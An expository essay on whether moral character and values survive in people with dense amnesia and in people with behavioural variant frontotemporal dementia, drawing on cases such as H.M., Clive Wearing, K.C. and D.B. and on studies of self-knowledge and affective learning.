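# Moral character in amnesia and frontotemporal dementia, and where values are kept

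## Memory, moral character and the two groups of patients

Moral character is a person's lasting moral traits, such as honesty, kindness and loyalty, as shown in conduct. Some people with brain damage lose nearly all memory of the events of their lives but keep much of their moral character. Others change morally while much of their memory still works. These two groups of patients bear on the old philosophical question of whether what a person cares about depends on remembering a past.

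The best-known patient with memory loss is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of what happened to him. He did not learn to recognise the staff who looked after him several times a day. Yet Corkin (2002), in *What’s new with the amnesic patient H.M.?*, described a courteous man with "high moral standards with respect to right and wrong in his personal conduct".

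Patients in the first years of behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a degeneration of the frontal and anterior temporal lobes, can show the reverse pattern. They may give a fair account of last week but have begun to steal. Theft is among the most common offences in this disease, according to research summarised by Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024) in *Case report*, and some patients can still say that what they did was wrong.

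At least on the surface, H.M. kept his values despite his amnesia, while the thief lost his even though he still had his memories. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people kept their values as memories of particular events. The rival idea is that experience builds values up as dispositions, which continue to shape choices even when the person can't recall the experiences, somewhat as the connection strengths ("weights") of a neural network do.

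### Kinds of memory and of amnesia

Suppose a woman had a painful filling at a new dentist's last spring. She can remember the afternoon, including the moment the drill slipped. This is episodic memory, the memory of particular events recalled as one's own experience. She also knows which street the dentist is on and that she is a nervous patient. This is semantic memory, general knowledge, including facts about oneself, that a person holds without recalling when they learned it. Her shoulders also tighten at the smell of clove oil. This is implicit learning, a change in behaviour or feeling through experience that the person need not be able to recall, so her shoulders might go on tightening even if she forgot the visit.

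Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form new memories after brain damage, and retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before it. Many patients have some of each. BrainFacts' *Patient Zero* describes partial retrograde amnesia in H.M. too, worst for the two years before his operation, with only fragments left from earlier. Other writers sometimes describe his memory of the years before the operation as intact. Dense amnesia is a severe loss of episodic memory that leaves most other abilities in place.

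Dense amnesia usually spares much of semantic memory. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018), a review of patient studies, reports that patients with hippocampal damage still know their home address and the name of their school. But they cannot clearly picture any one moment. Most researchers now think that vivid recall fails for every period of life, though some hold that remote memories can do without the hippocampus. The gap between general knowledge and recall is especially sharp in K.C., who had widespread brain damage from a motorcycle accident. According to *The case of K.C.* (2005), he kept much of his general knowledge, including knowledge about himself, but could not recollect any event he had lived through.

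### The brain regions and the diseases

The hippocampus is a structure in the medial temporal lobe of each hemisphere, and people need it to form and relive episodic memories. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps people value options and respond emotionally to harm. The amnesic patients whose character interests philosophers mostly have damage to the hippocampus, while bvFTD damages the vmPFC among other areas.

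Clinicians diagnose bvFTD from behaviour, supported by brain scans. Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, published the criteria of an international consortium, under which a "possible" diagnosis takes a progressive decline and at least three of six features:

- disinhibition
- apathy or inertia
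- loss of sympathy or empathy
- repetitive or compulsive behaviour
- changes in eating, such as bingeing
- poor planning and other executive skills, with episodic memory and spatial skills holding up relatively well

In their sample, symptoms began at 58 on average, and patients lived for about eight years afterwards.

Good memory is therefore only part of one optional feature, and it need only be relatively good. Of 137 people whose underlying degeneration was confirmed by autopsy, 118 met the criteria for possible bvFTD. The other 19 were older, and most of them had marked memory impairment. So the disease can damage memory from early on. Studies that recruit patients by these criteria will also probably include fewer people with poor memory, which will make the contrast with amnesia look sharper than it is.

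The semantic variant is a form of frontotemporal dementia that begins with the loss of word meanings and concepts. A patient may ask what a lemon is and still remember yesterday's lunch. Alzheimer's disease typically begins with failing memory, and disturbed behaviour tends to come later, which makes its patients a useful comparison. They break rules too, but *Criminal behavior in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimerʼs disease* attributes their offences mainly to tasks they can no longer manage, as when they forget to pay a bill or have an accident at a confusing junction. Patients may leave a shop without paying because they forgot or because they don't care, and only indifference suggests a change of values.

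### Five things that "values survive" can mean

A value here means a lasting disposition to care about something and to let it influence one's choices. Patients can keep one part of this disposition and lose another, and writers who say that an amnesic patient's values survived may mean any of five things.

They may mean that his conduct has stayed the same. Researchers learn about this mostly from people who knew the patient before the illness. On the Iowa Scales of Personality Change, for example, a relative rates the patient's traits as they were then and as they are now. A relative sees far more of the patient than a doctor does in an hour, but the "before" rating depends on the relative's memory and goodwill. Conduct can also improve for reasons unrelated to values. The patient of Karcher and colleagues had committed extortion and sexual harassment by e-mail. Two years later he was living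 in assisted care and no longer had behavioural problems, but he was still emotionally blunted, and by then he could not use a computer.

Stable preferences concern what someone consistently likes and chooses. In a delay discounting task, a researcher might offer £5 now or £15 in a week, and use many such choices to work out how much less the person values a reward when it is delayed. Hardly anyone takes such a test before an accident, so researchers usually have to compare the patient with healthy people of similar age, and "stable" then means little more than "typical". A stable preference also need not be a moral one, since a man may go on liking the same music but stop caring whether his children are well.

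Accurate self-description is easier to test, because a psychologist can ask patients how well each trait on a list describes them. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, did this with W.J., a woman who temporarily lost access to her episodic memory after a head injury. Her judgements of herself during the amnesia were consistent with those she made after it lifted. But showing that they were accurate also requires ratings from people who know her, because a person can be consistently wrong about how kind she is.

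Normal moral judgement means ordinary verdicts on whether an act is right or acceptable. Researchers usually test it with a set of written cases. In the harshest, the respondent must say whether to kill one person with his own hands to save several others. Researchers label acceptance "utilitarian" (based on the number of lives saved) and refusal "deontological" (based on a rule against the killing). The cases have no agreed correct answers, so a result is normal if it resembles the answers of healthy people. By that standard, McCormick and colleagues report somewhat altered judgement after both kinds of brain damage, with more acceptance after vmPFC damage and, on much thinner evidence, more refusal after hippocampal damage.

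Concern that moves action is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by having values, and it is the hardest of the five to measure. Researchers can record skin conductance, which reflects slight changes in sweating that accompany emotion, while a patient considers a harmful act, but this measures arousal rather than conduct. To study how feeling leads to conduct, they rely heavily on case histories, and the man in the report by Karcher and colleagues shows why this needs separate attention. He had worked for one company for over twenty years and had no criminal record. Then he demanded several thousand Swiss francs from a former business associate, threatening to go to the police with accusations of illegal dealings. He told the psychiatrists that he had known this was illegal and had put the short-term profit first. He also wrote the victim a letter of apology. The experts concluded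 that emotional blunting had left him indifferent to the risks and unable to restrain himself.

Swiss law has a place for this combination. Under Article 19 of the criminal code, a severe mental disorder removes liability if it takes away the capacity to see that an act is wrong, or if it takes away the capacity to act on that insight. The experts found the man not responsible, although he had known what he was doing. (He is an imperfect example of preserved memory, it should be said. At the examination, a year after the offences, he had episodic memory problems and delusions as well.)

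### The claim that a self needs episodic memory

The philosophical tradition starts with John Locke, who argued in the chapter on identity he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694 that a person reaches as far back as his consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts. He called "person" a forensic term, used to settle which actions someone must answer for. On the usual reading, consciousness of a past action means remembering it, so a man who has wholly and permanently forgotten a stretch of his life is not the same person as the one who lived it.

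In *Memory: From Mind to Molecules* (1999), the neuroscientists Larry Squire and Eric Kandel made the looser claim that memory holds a mental life together. This is hard to deny if "memory" includes habits and learned feelings, and amnesic patients are not counterexamples, since they keep many of both. The claim becomes controversial when "memory" means the recollection of events.

The philosopher Carl Craver stated the controversial version in a general form in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012), in order to dispute it. The claim is that episodic memory is necessary for some capacity, and that nobody can be a self, a person or an agent without that capacity. Writers can choose different capacities, such as knowing one's own traits, caring about one's future, or taking responsibility for what one has done. The general form is useful because it divides a large thesis into smaller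 ones that researchers can test by studying patients.

If even one patient without episodic memory has one of these capacities, however unusual he may be, then that capacity does not require episodic memory. Episodic memory could still contribute to it, since something can help without being necessary. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare groups and see whether amnesic patients do worse on average, or manage only in the easier cases.

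Someone who thinks episodic memory is necessary could reply that the patient may have a little of it left, or may pass the test in some other way. Patients with hippocampal damage do as well as healthy people at working out what a character in a story thinks or feels, but McCormick and colleagues suggest that they could be reasoning from general knowledge about how the average person would react. Consistent with this, one patient with developmental amnesia, which begins early in life, could infer the experiences of strangers but had trouble with those of people she knew.

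The most serious reply, to my mind the only one that better testing cannot remove, concerns timing.

H.M. was 27 when he had his operation, so he had formed his character while his episodic memory still worked. His later courtesy is evidence that a person can keep a moral character without such memory, but we cannot tell from adults who lose their memory whether a person could acquire one without it.

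### Double dissociation

If amnesic patients fail a memory test but pass a test of conduct, the result is a single dissociation. The memory test may simply be harder, so that any damaged brain would fail it first. But difficulty alone cannot explain the results if patients with bvFTD pass the memory test and fail the conduct test. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which each kind of damage impairs the ability that the other spares, a double dissociation. They infer from it that the two abilities depend on at least partly different brain mechanisms. The inference does not establish how much the two abilities share or in what form the brain keeps either.

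Real patients fit the pattern less neatly. There are few of them, and McCormick and colleagues found surprisingly few tasks that researchers had given to both people with hippocampal damage and people with vmPFC damage. Results from so few patients may depend heavily on what those people were like before they fell ill.

Damage also often extends beyond the region named in a study's title. K.C.'s injuries included the vmPFC as well as both hippocampi. Three main pathways connect the two regions, so a lesion in one can cut off the other. Many vmPFC lesions come from a burst aneurysm, and the metal clip surgeons use to stop the bleeding can rule out an MRI scan that would show how far the damage goes. When a patient has lost a capacity, extra damage makes it unclear which injury caused the loss. But when he has kept the capacity, extra damage does not weaken the argument that episodic memory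 isn't necessary for it, because that argument requires only that his episodic memory is gone.

Damage to the vmPFC can also impair memory. In one study, patients with this damage gave strikingly little detail when recounting whole events from their lives. In another, such patients described a single moment from an event as fully as healthy people did. A researcher who used only the second task would therefore report a clean dissociation from amnesia, despite the impairment found with the first.

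Even with two groups of patients, changes in memory are easier to measure than changes in character. Psychologists can test memory formally and compare patients' scores with those of healthy people, but much of the evidence on conduct comes from relatives and court files. A memory test can pick up a slight loss that would be hard to notice in someone's kindness, where people may put it down to tiredness or trouble at work. An amnesic patient under constant care also has few chances to be unkind in ways that anyone would record.

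## Character and self-knowledge in people with dense amnesia

A wife or mother can compare an amnesic patient's character before and after his amnesia, but a researcher who met him later can only describe him as she found him. This difference matters when reading accounts of H.M., Clive Wearing and K.C., three patients who often come up in discussions of memory and the self.

### Character as other people describe it

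The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin wrote that H.M. had high moral standards and was altruistic. He took part in experiments for about fifty years, and he liked the idea that what researchers learned from him might help other people. He is unlikely to have been returning favours, because he did not remember the people who tested him. Corkin first met him in 1962, nine years after his operation, so her account is good evidence that he had moral standards while he was amnesic, but weaker evidence that he had held the same standards before.

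H.M.'s brain damage extended beyond his hippocampi. In *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*, Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) compared K.C.'s brain after his death with those of other amnesic patients. They report that H.M. lacked most or all of both amygdalae, which are involved in fear and other emotions, but retained some tissue at the back of each hippocampus. He also had a small lesion in the left orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye. Later tests found that even his childhood memories were severely impoverished.

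He also had blunted affect, meaning he expressed little emotion. This could explain his good manners, since a placid man has few bad impulses to control, but it is a less convincing explanation of a wish to help strangers.

Clive Wearing, an English musician who conducted choirs and worked for the BBC, developed herpes encephalitis in 1985, when he was 46. The infection destroyed both hippocampi and damaged other parts of his brain. He could remember new experiences for less than a minute, often only for seconds, and had lost nearly all memory of events from his earlier life. His wife Deborah described him in her memoir *Forever Today* (2005), and the neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about them both in *The Abyss* (2007). Whenever Deborah came into the room, he greeted her with joy, as though she had been away for years. He could also still play the piano and conduct a choir, but minutes later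 he did not remember doing so.

Deborah Wearing knew her husband before his illness, so she could recognise his attachment to her as an old one. His greetings show that he still cared for her, but the strength of his attachment is hard to judge from them. His amnesia probably made them more intense, because he could not remember that she had been there even five minutes earlier. In the early years he was often in despair, and he filled a diary with announcements that he had just woken up for the first time.

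K.C. (Kent Cochrane) had his motorcycle accident in October 1981, at age 30. Afterwards, when shown old family photographs, he could name people he had known but could not recollect anything about the occasions pictured. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, describe him as very polite, cooperative and friendly. Others who worked with him mention his humour and steady tastes. He took part in research for nearly three decades, which gave them plenty of time to observe him.

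But K.C.'s personality did change after the accident. Both he and people who had known him described his earlier self as thrill-seeking and extroverted, whereas afterwards he was tranquil and reserved. According to Gao and colleagues, as a young man he spent late nights in bars, travelled to Mardi Gras with fraternity brothers and took risks that probably contributed to several mishaps. After the accident he rarely started a conversation, and he preferred safe bets in a card game that offered larger prizes for riskier ones.

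### Why K.C. became quieter

Amnesia might make anyone quieter, because it is hard to talk about a weekend you cannot remember or to plan an adventure. K.C. also lost his job and his independence, and he was 30 at the time of the accident, an age when many people are about to become calmer anyway.

K.C.'s brain damage offers another explanation, because it went far beyond his memory system. Compared with healthy people of his age at death, he had lost 83 per cent of the volume of his left hippocampus and 91 per cent of his right. Gao and colleagues also found a lesion about five centimetres long in the upper part of the left frontal lobe, smaller bruises in the orbitofrontal cortex, and damage to the thalamus and the visual cortex. Orbitofrontal damage often makes people act more rashly, but the opposite happened to K.C. Damage higher up in the frontal lobes often reduces initiative. That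 would fit K.C., who seldom spoke first and produced few words when a psychologist asked him to list as many as he could.

Another patient makes it less likely that amnesia alone explains K.C.'s reserve. Davidson and colleagues also studied D.A., who lost his memory to encephalitis in 1993. He had to give up his profession, but he remained warm and gregarious, and he used jokes to cover for what he had forgotten. His damage included both hippocampi and the orbitofrontal cortex, so it was hardly more selective than K.C.'s, but they don't report a lesion in his upper frontal lobe. Two men are too few to settle the matter, but K.C.'s wider brain damage is a better explanation of his reserve than his amnesia. Relatives' ratings of patients with damage confined to the hippocampus would be a fairer test.

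K.C. is therefore a poor example of an unchanged personality. But thrill-seeking is part of temperament, and someone can lose it without becoming less honest or kind. It is harder to say whether K.C. was as polite and cooperative before 1981, because accounts of his youth are mostly about the bars and the accidents. As with H.M., the most secure conclusion is limited to the years of amnesia. K.C. treated other people decently for more than thirty years while unable to recollect a single event of his life.

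### A character formed without normal episodic memory

Unlike these men, who became amnesic as adults, Davidson and colleagues' third patient, H.C., never developed normal episodic memory. Both her hippocampi are much smaller than normal, probably because she lacked oxygen when she was a week old. She has average intelligence and normal general knowledge, and she finished an ordinary high school and a year of community college. At 23 she was friendly, even-tempered and talkative. She told jokes and stories with great animation, though usually ones she had told before.

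H.C.'s case is some evidence that a person can acquire an agreeable character without normal episodic memory. But part of her hippocampus remains, and she has some episodic memory, though it is poor, so she may have relied on that. Being agreeable is also only part of moral character. A cheerful person can be unreliable or unfair, and nobody seems to have tested H.C. for either.

### What happened to their close relationships

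People show much of their character in how they treat family and friends over many years. Davidson and colleagues asked who each patient's close contacts were, how close the relationships were and how often the patient spoke with each contact. K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife answered for them, because the men's answers would have depended on memory. H.C. answered for herself, and her mother and fiancé gave similar answers. The researchers compared the two men with 20 healthy men, and H.C. with 18 healthy young women.

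K.C. had five close relationships and D.A. had six. The healthy men averaged almost ten but ranged from 2 to 22, so both patients were within the normal range. Family made up 80 per cent of K.C.'s close contacts and 83 per cent of D.A.'s, compared with about half for the healthy men. K.C. had made no new close friends in three decades of amnesia, and D.A. had made one in two decades. The healthy men had made about five over three decades and about three over two, although some had made none. With so few patients, these differences could easily be due to chance. The one clear difference was in social activities such as visiting neighbours and volunteering, where both patients had the lowest possible score.

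K.C.'s relationships were, by his mother's account, about as close as those of the healthy men. D.A.'s were slightly less close. Both men had mostly stayed close to the people they loved before their amnesia and had grown close to hardly anyone new.

Amnesic patients can still be interested in other people, even though they often don't learn who someone is after hundreds of meetings and lose track of what has happened to old friends. A patient may ask a friend how his father is when the father died last year. The question sounds callous, but the patient asks it out of concern and doesn't remember the death.

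Amnesia does not rule out new attachments either. H.C. had seven close relationships, about as many as the other young women, and she was engaged to be married. Only two were with people outside her family, compared with an average of about five for the other women. Davidson and colleagues also mention Angie, a densely amnesic woman whom other researchers had studied. She formed several close relationships after her injury and married again.

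### Asking patients about their own traits

In a typical trait-rating test, the patient rates how well adjectives such as "kind" or "lazy" describe them, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "definitely". The patient repeats the test some weeks later, and someone who knows the patient also rates them on the same list. The researchers then calculate the correlation between two sets of ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one set doesn't help predict the other.

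The correlation between the patient's two ratings measures consistency, and the correlation between her ratings and the other person's measures accuracy, at least as that person sees her. A high correlation can mislead, because most people like to claim the nice words and reject the nasty ones. Two people who both rated the patient this way would appear to agree even if neither knew much about her.

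W.J. was an 18-year-old student who fell and hit her head early in her second term at college. Five days later she knew which classes she had taken in her first term and the names of her teachers and friends, but she could not remember any events from the past six or seven months. Klein and colleagues read her 24 words, such as "river" and "lonely", and asked her for a memory from the last six months to go with each. She produced none, whereas three healthy students produced one for 96 per cent of the words. W.J. then rated how well 80 adjectives described her since she had come to college, and again four weeks later, when her memories had returned.

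The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, close to the 0.78 for two healthy women. Her boyfriend's ratings of her correlated with her own at 0.65, the same as in the healthy couples. She accepted 19 unflattering words, including "boring" and "undependable", and turned down flattering ones such as "polite", so she was not just choosing the nice words.

She might still have been guessing from what she remembered of high school. To check, Klein and colleagues had also asked her, while she was amnesic, to describe herself as she had been then. Those ratings correlated less strongly, at 0.53, with her later description of her college self. So while amnesic she apparently knew something about her college self that she could not have worked out from high school alone. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant, and it comes from one person. Klein and colleagues also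 concede that some older memories, or memories that the cue words did not bring up, could have helped her.

D.B.'s amnesia was far more severe. At 78, he had a heart attack while playing basketball, which probably reduced the oxygen supply to his brain. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, tested him about two months later. He could not remember a single event from his life. He responded to six of 24 cue words, but his family said his answers jumbled fragments from different times. His general knowledge was also impaired. He answered 42 per cent of questions about facts of his own life, compared with 92 per cent for two healthy people of similar age, and he thought British explorers had discovered America around 1812.

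Despite his amnesia, D.B.'s ratings of himself on 60 adjectives were about as consistent over a week as those of two healthy participants (correlations of 0.69 for him and 0.74 for them). His ratings also agreed with his daughter's ratings of him about as well as the healthy participants' ratings agreed with their children's (0.64 and 0.62). Some of this agreement could have come from both father and daughter choosing flattering words, so Klein and colleagues also compared D.B.'s ratings with those the healthy participants' children gave their own parents. That correlation averaged only 0.30, so most of his agreement with his daughter must have concerned him in particular.

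D.B. had lost much of his knowledge of his daughter, whom he had known for 48 years, but not of himself. His ratings of her correlated at 0.23 with her ratings of herself, which was not reliably above zero, while the correlation for healthy parents was 0.61.

### Self-images that are out of date

D.B.'s daughter rated him within months of his heart attack, so she may have drawn on decades of earlier experience and described him as he was before it. *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status* (Tolea and Galvin, 2020) reports that relatives tend to describe the person before the illness when clinicians ask about a patient's lifelong traits. If D.B. and his daughter both did this, their agreement would not be evidence that he knew what he was like now. Researchers need patients whose character has changed to find out whether amnesic people update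 their knowledge of their own character.

In 1993, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C., who had become amnesic after an accident, to rate himself twice on a list of adjectives. Klein and colleagues report that K.C. gave the same answer 78 per cent of the time and agreed with his mother on 73 per cent of the words. By the usual account of the study, his ratings matched his quiet personality after the accident rather than his earlier one. Gao and colleagues therefore include knowledge of his own traits among the few things he learned while amnesic. He could also say that he had once been a thrill-seeker, so he seems to have known about both personalities.

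*Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) describes K.R., an elderly woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her family and carers agreed that the disease had changed her personality. Her ratings of herself were consistent, but they matched her family's description of her before the illness much better than they matched her present behaviour.

It is unlikely that an injury leaves people able to revise their self-image while Alzheimer's disease does not, although the cases of K.C. and K.R. alone could suggest this. The evidence comes from *Who Are You?* (Garland, Vaidya and colleagues, 2021), a study of seven people with a rare and severe anterograde amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobes, found through a registry of neurological patients. At five retests over a year, the patients filled in the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire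 that measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood) and openness to experience. Their caregivers rated them on the same traits.

The patients described themselves in much the same way throughout the year. This consistency is more impressive than it would be in healthy people, who can remember and repeat some of their previous answers. The patients' descriptions differed from their caregivers' descriptions of them, but the gap was smaller when the caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the brain damage. Garland and colleagues concluded that a person can have a stable sense of self without forming new memories of facts and events, but may need such memories to keep it up to date.

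The patients probably kept describing themselves as they had been before they became ill. Someone who has become irritable since her illness would normally learn this from many small episodes, such as snapping at her sister and seeing her flinch. If she forgets each episode within minutes, they can't add up to change her view that she is easy-going. Her relatives may tell her that she has changed, but she will forget that too.

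Other factors could explain part of the gap. Someone exhausted by years of caregiving may exaggerate how much the patient has changed, or remember the person before the illness too fondly. If patients also think well of themselves, their self-descriptions will match that fond memory even if neither is accurate. Disagreement is also not unique to dense amnesia. Tolea and Galvin compared the self-ratings of 79 people at a clinic, most of them with some cognitive impairment, with ratings by someone close to them. Agreement was only moderate, and the informants rated the patients as less agreeable than the patients rated themselves.

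Time may explain why K.C. learned about his new personality when the seven patients apparently did not learn about theirs. Tulving tested him about twelve years after the accident, and K.C. could learn some new facts if he met them often enough without too much else to confuse him. His change was also conspicuous, and his family must have mentioned it many times. The difference may instead depend on the damage around the hippocampus, because K.C. kept some neighbouring areas that may help people learn facts slowly. No study has compared him with the seven patients closely enough to choose between these explanations.

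### Stored summaries or introspection

In their paper on D.B., Klein and colleagues contrast two accounts of how people judge their own traits. In the first, people recall things they have done and work out how well the trait word fits. In the second, which Klein defends, past experience has already left a summary in semantic memory, such as "I am usually kind", which people can retrieve without recalling the events behind it. On this account, someone could know that he is kind even if he cannot remember doing anything kind.

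Earlier experiments with healthy people supported the idea that people judge their traits from stored summaries. If people had to recall kind acts to decide whether "kind" describes them, then making that judgment should help them retrieve a memory of being kind more quickly afterwards. But people who had just judged themselves were no quicker than people who had done an unrelated task with the same word. Critics replied that people might have recalled the acts too faintly for the test to detect. Cases like those of K.C. and D.B. answer this objection, because these patients had no acts to recall and could still judge themselves.

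This rules out recollection as the only source of self-knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the answer comes from semantic memory. Klein and colleagues tested D.B. partly because of this problem. If people store trait summaries with the rest of their general knowledge, then D.B., whose general knowledge was damaged, should have been worse at describing himself, but he wasn't. Klein and colleagues inferred that the brain has mechanisms for knowing one's own traits that can survive the loss of other knowledge, even knowledge of one's own daughter.

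D.B.'s results have a simpler explanation. A man asked whether he is patient might imagine standing in a slow queue and notice that the idea annoys him. He would be answering by introspection, from how he reacts now, and would need no stored summary. D.B. could do this for himself but not for his daughter, because he had no access to her reactions. Klein's account requires a separate store to explain the same difference.

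The two explanations predict different things when a person has changed. Someone who introspects should describe their present character, while someone who relies on a stored summary may describe how they were years ago. K.R. and the seven patients of Garland and colleagues seem to have described their former selves, as one would expect if their summaries had stopped changing. If they had relied mainly on introspection, they should have noticed the changes their caregivers noticed. W.J.'s case is also hard to explain by introspection alone, because she could describe how she had been in high school as well as at college, and people can't learn what they used to be like by examining how they feel now.

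K.C.'s ratings fit introspection better, since they apparently matched his new personality. But he may also have slowly revised his summaries based on what people told him and how his days went. He could not imagine detailed events in his own future, which would have made one kind of introspection difficult. Perhaps he could think of a noisy party, without picturing it in detail, and know that he would rather stay at home.

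The evidence favours Klein's summaries as the main source of trait ratings, with some room for introspection. It would be stronger if researchers had a patient with the opposite problem, who remembered the events of her life perfectly well but could not say which traits she has. Klein and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that such a patient could exist if the two systems are independent, but they did not know of one. Without such a case, there is only a single dissociation between remembering one's past and knowing one's traits.

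### Knowing one's values and having them

A trait rating expresses a belief about oneself, which is different from the trait even when the belief is true. Suppose a generous man has a brain injury and stops caring whether his friends are in trouble. If his self-image dates from before the injury, he will still sincerely call himself generous. Conversely, a man with a bad temper may mellow during years of illness but keep warning new nurses about his temper.

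Trait ratings also measure values only roughly. The lists mix moral words with words such as "sociable" and "boring", so with 60 or 80 adjectives, a patient could be quite wrong about his honesty and still agree well with his daughter overall. The Big Five have the same drawback. Agreeableness overlaps with kindness, but someone can become shy or anxious without any change in what he cares about. The gap between the seven patients' ratings and their caregivers' may therefore have little to do with morals.

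To learn what a patient values, researchers have to compare how he describes himself with something else he does. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, for example, K.C. most often agreed with statements expressing warm feelings about the past and concern for the future. Gao and colleagues call this surprising, because he could neither recollect his past nor imagine events in his future. On its own, the result could reflect an old self-image or a wish to sound sensible. It is more believable because he also took the future into account when he chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

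A self-image might still help to keep someone's conduct steady. A woman who thinks of herself as honest has a reason to hand in a wallet she finds, even when she is tempted to keep it. An old self-image could likewise serve an amnesic patient as a reminder of how she means to behave. But it cannot be enough, because the seven patients, if their caregivers were right, kept their old self-image and changed anyway. People with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia also often describe themselves as they were before the disease, while their families find them quite different.

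## Learning likes, dislikes and attitudes without remembering why

H.M., Clive Wearing and K.C. may have kept values they had before their amnesia. A person might need episodic memory to acquire a value but not to keep it. Similarly, a stroke can leave a woman unable to learn a foreign language although she still speaks the one she grew up with.

To test whether a patient can learn a like or dislike without remembering why, a researcher has to give him an experience after the injury and show that it changed what he likes or avoids, at a time when he can't recall it. The change should last longer than a passing mood, and the researcher has to rule out that the patient would have had the same preference anyway. Few of the experiments do all of this.

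### Learning whom to like and whom to avoid

The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède published the oldest experiment in 1911. His patient had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her as they shook hands. Some time later she was reluctant to shake his hand, although, according to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, she had no specific recollection of the prick. When he pressed her for a reason, she answered that people sometimes hide pins in their hands.

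Her answer suggests that she had kept some information about the pin and lost only the knowledge of where it came from. The demonstration also had no control, such as a colleague offering her a hand, so she may have become wary of handshakes in general rather than learned something about Claparède. In any case, learning to avoid pain is much simpler than acquiring a value, since most animals can do it.

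Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, compared patients who had Korsakoff's syndrome with two groups of similar age and education: alcoholics without the syndrome and people who were not alcoholics. In the first experiment, everyone listened to unfamiliar melodies, then heard them again five minutes later along with new ones. Healthy people tend to like a tune more once they have heard it a few times. The patients' liking for the old melodies increased as much as the other groups' did, even though the patients were much worse at recognising which melodies they had heard.

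The second experiment is closer to morality. The same people saw photographs of two men and heard a life story for each. According to *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions*, one man had done noble things, such as saving someone's life, and the other had done immoral things, such as abusing his wife. About 20 days later, the Korsakoff patients could recall almost nothing from the stories, but 78 per cent preferred the good man, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also rated the bad man less favourably.

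Twenty days is too long for a mood to last, so the patients had learned something about these two faces. Johnson and colleagues had already asked for their opinions, starting about two hours after the stories, so some patients may have been repeating an earlier answer, though they would have had to learn that answer too. The patients' ratings of the men were less extreme than those of the other groups. Their feelings may have been weaker, or the others may have had similar feelings but also remembered the wife-beating and rated the man lower for it.

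Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio used real encounters instead of stories. Their patient, Boswell, had lost the whole medial temporal lobe on both sides, including the hippocampi and amygdalae, along with connected areas further forward. He could not learn any new facts or learn to recognise new faces. Damasio described the procedure in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999). Over five days, one member of staff was consistently pleasant to Boswell, another was neutral, and a third was brusque and gave him tedious tests. The researchers then showed him sets of four photographs, each set including one of the three, and asked whom he would go to for help and who was his friend.

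Boswell said he knew none of them. He still picked the pleasant person more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. He picked the neutral person about as often as he would have by guessing, and the unpleasant one almost never. Damasio had given the unpleasant part to a young woman whose company Boswell would normally have enjoyed, so his usual taste can't explain why he avoided her.

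In *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, Tranel and Damasio (1993) argued that only a patient as severely affected as Boswell could provide this evidence, because someone with even a little factual memory might dimly remember that a certain nurse was rude and choose accordingly. This is a fair criticism of the studies of Korsakoff patients, who often remember something. But Boswell was a single patient with unusually extensive damage, and he met only three people in the experiment.

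He could learn this without his amygdalae, which is surprising because people with damaged amygdalae often don't develop a bodily reaction to a signal that comes before an unpleasant noise, even though they can say which signal it was. Patients with hippocampal damage show the reverse. Todorov and Olson, in *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces* (2008), also found that the amygdala seemed to matter. They showed patients faces paired with descriptions of good or bad behaviour and later asked them to rate how trustworthy, likeable and competent each person was. A patient with hippocampal damage learned the associations well. Two patients with damage to the amygdala and the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe, barely learned them.

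These results may differ because the patients learned in different ways. Boswell had five days of pleasant or unpleasant treatment, and he did not have to interpret anything to dislike a tedious test. Todorov and Olson's patients had brief descriptions, which a person has to understand before they can affect his feelings. The temporal pole contributes to knowledge about people, so damage there could have stopped the descriptions from having much effect. Neither study suggests that people need the hippocampus to learn whom to like.

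This kind of learning is also common in people with normal memories. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* cites research in which people typically formed an impression of someone as they received information, and later kept the impression without remembering what it was based on. For example, someone may distrust a colleague but no longer remember why. *Like a rolling stone* (2022), a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, argues that learning the emotional value of experiences is crucial for developing and sustaining relationships. That would help explain how Angie could remarry after her injury despite her dense amnesia.

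### Do people come to like what they have chosen?

People often seem to like something more after choosing it and to like the rejected alternative less. Psychologists usually explain this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by deciding that it wasn't so attractive. If this change in liking depended on conscious reasoning about the choice, a person who forgot the choice should not show it.

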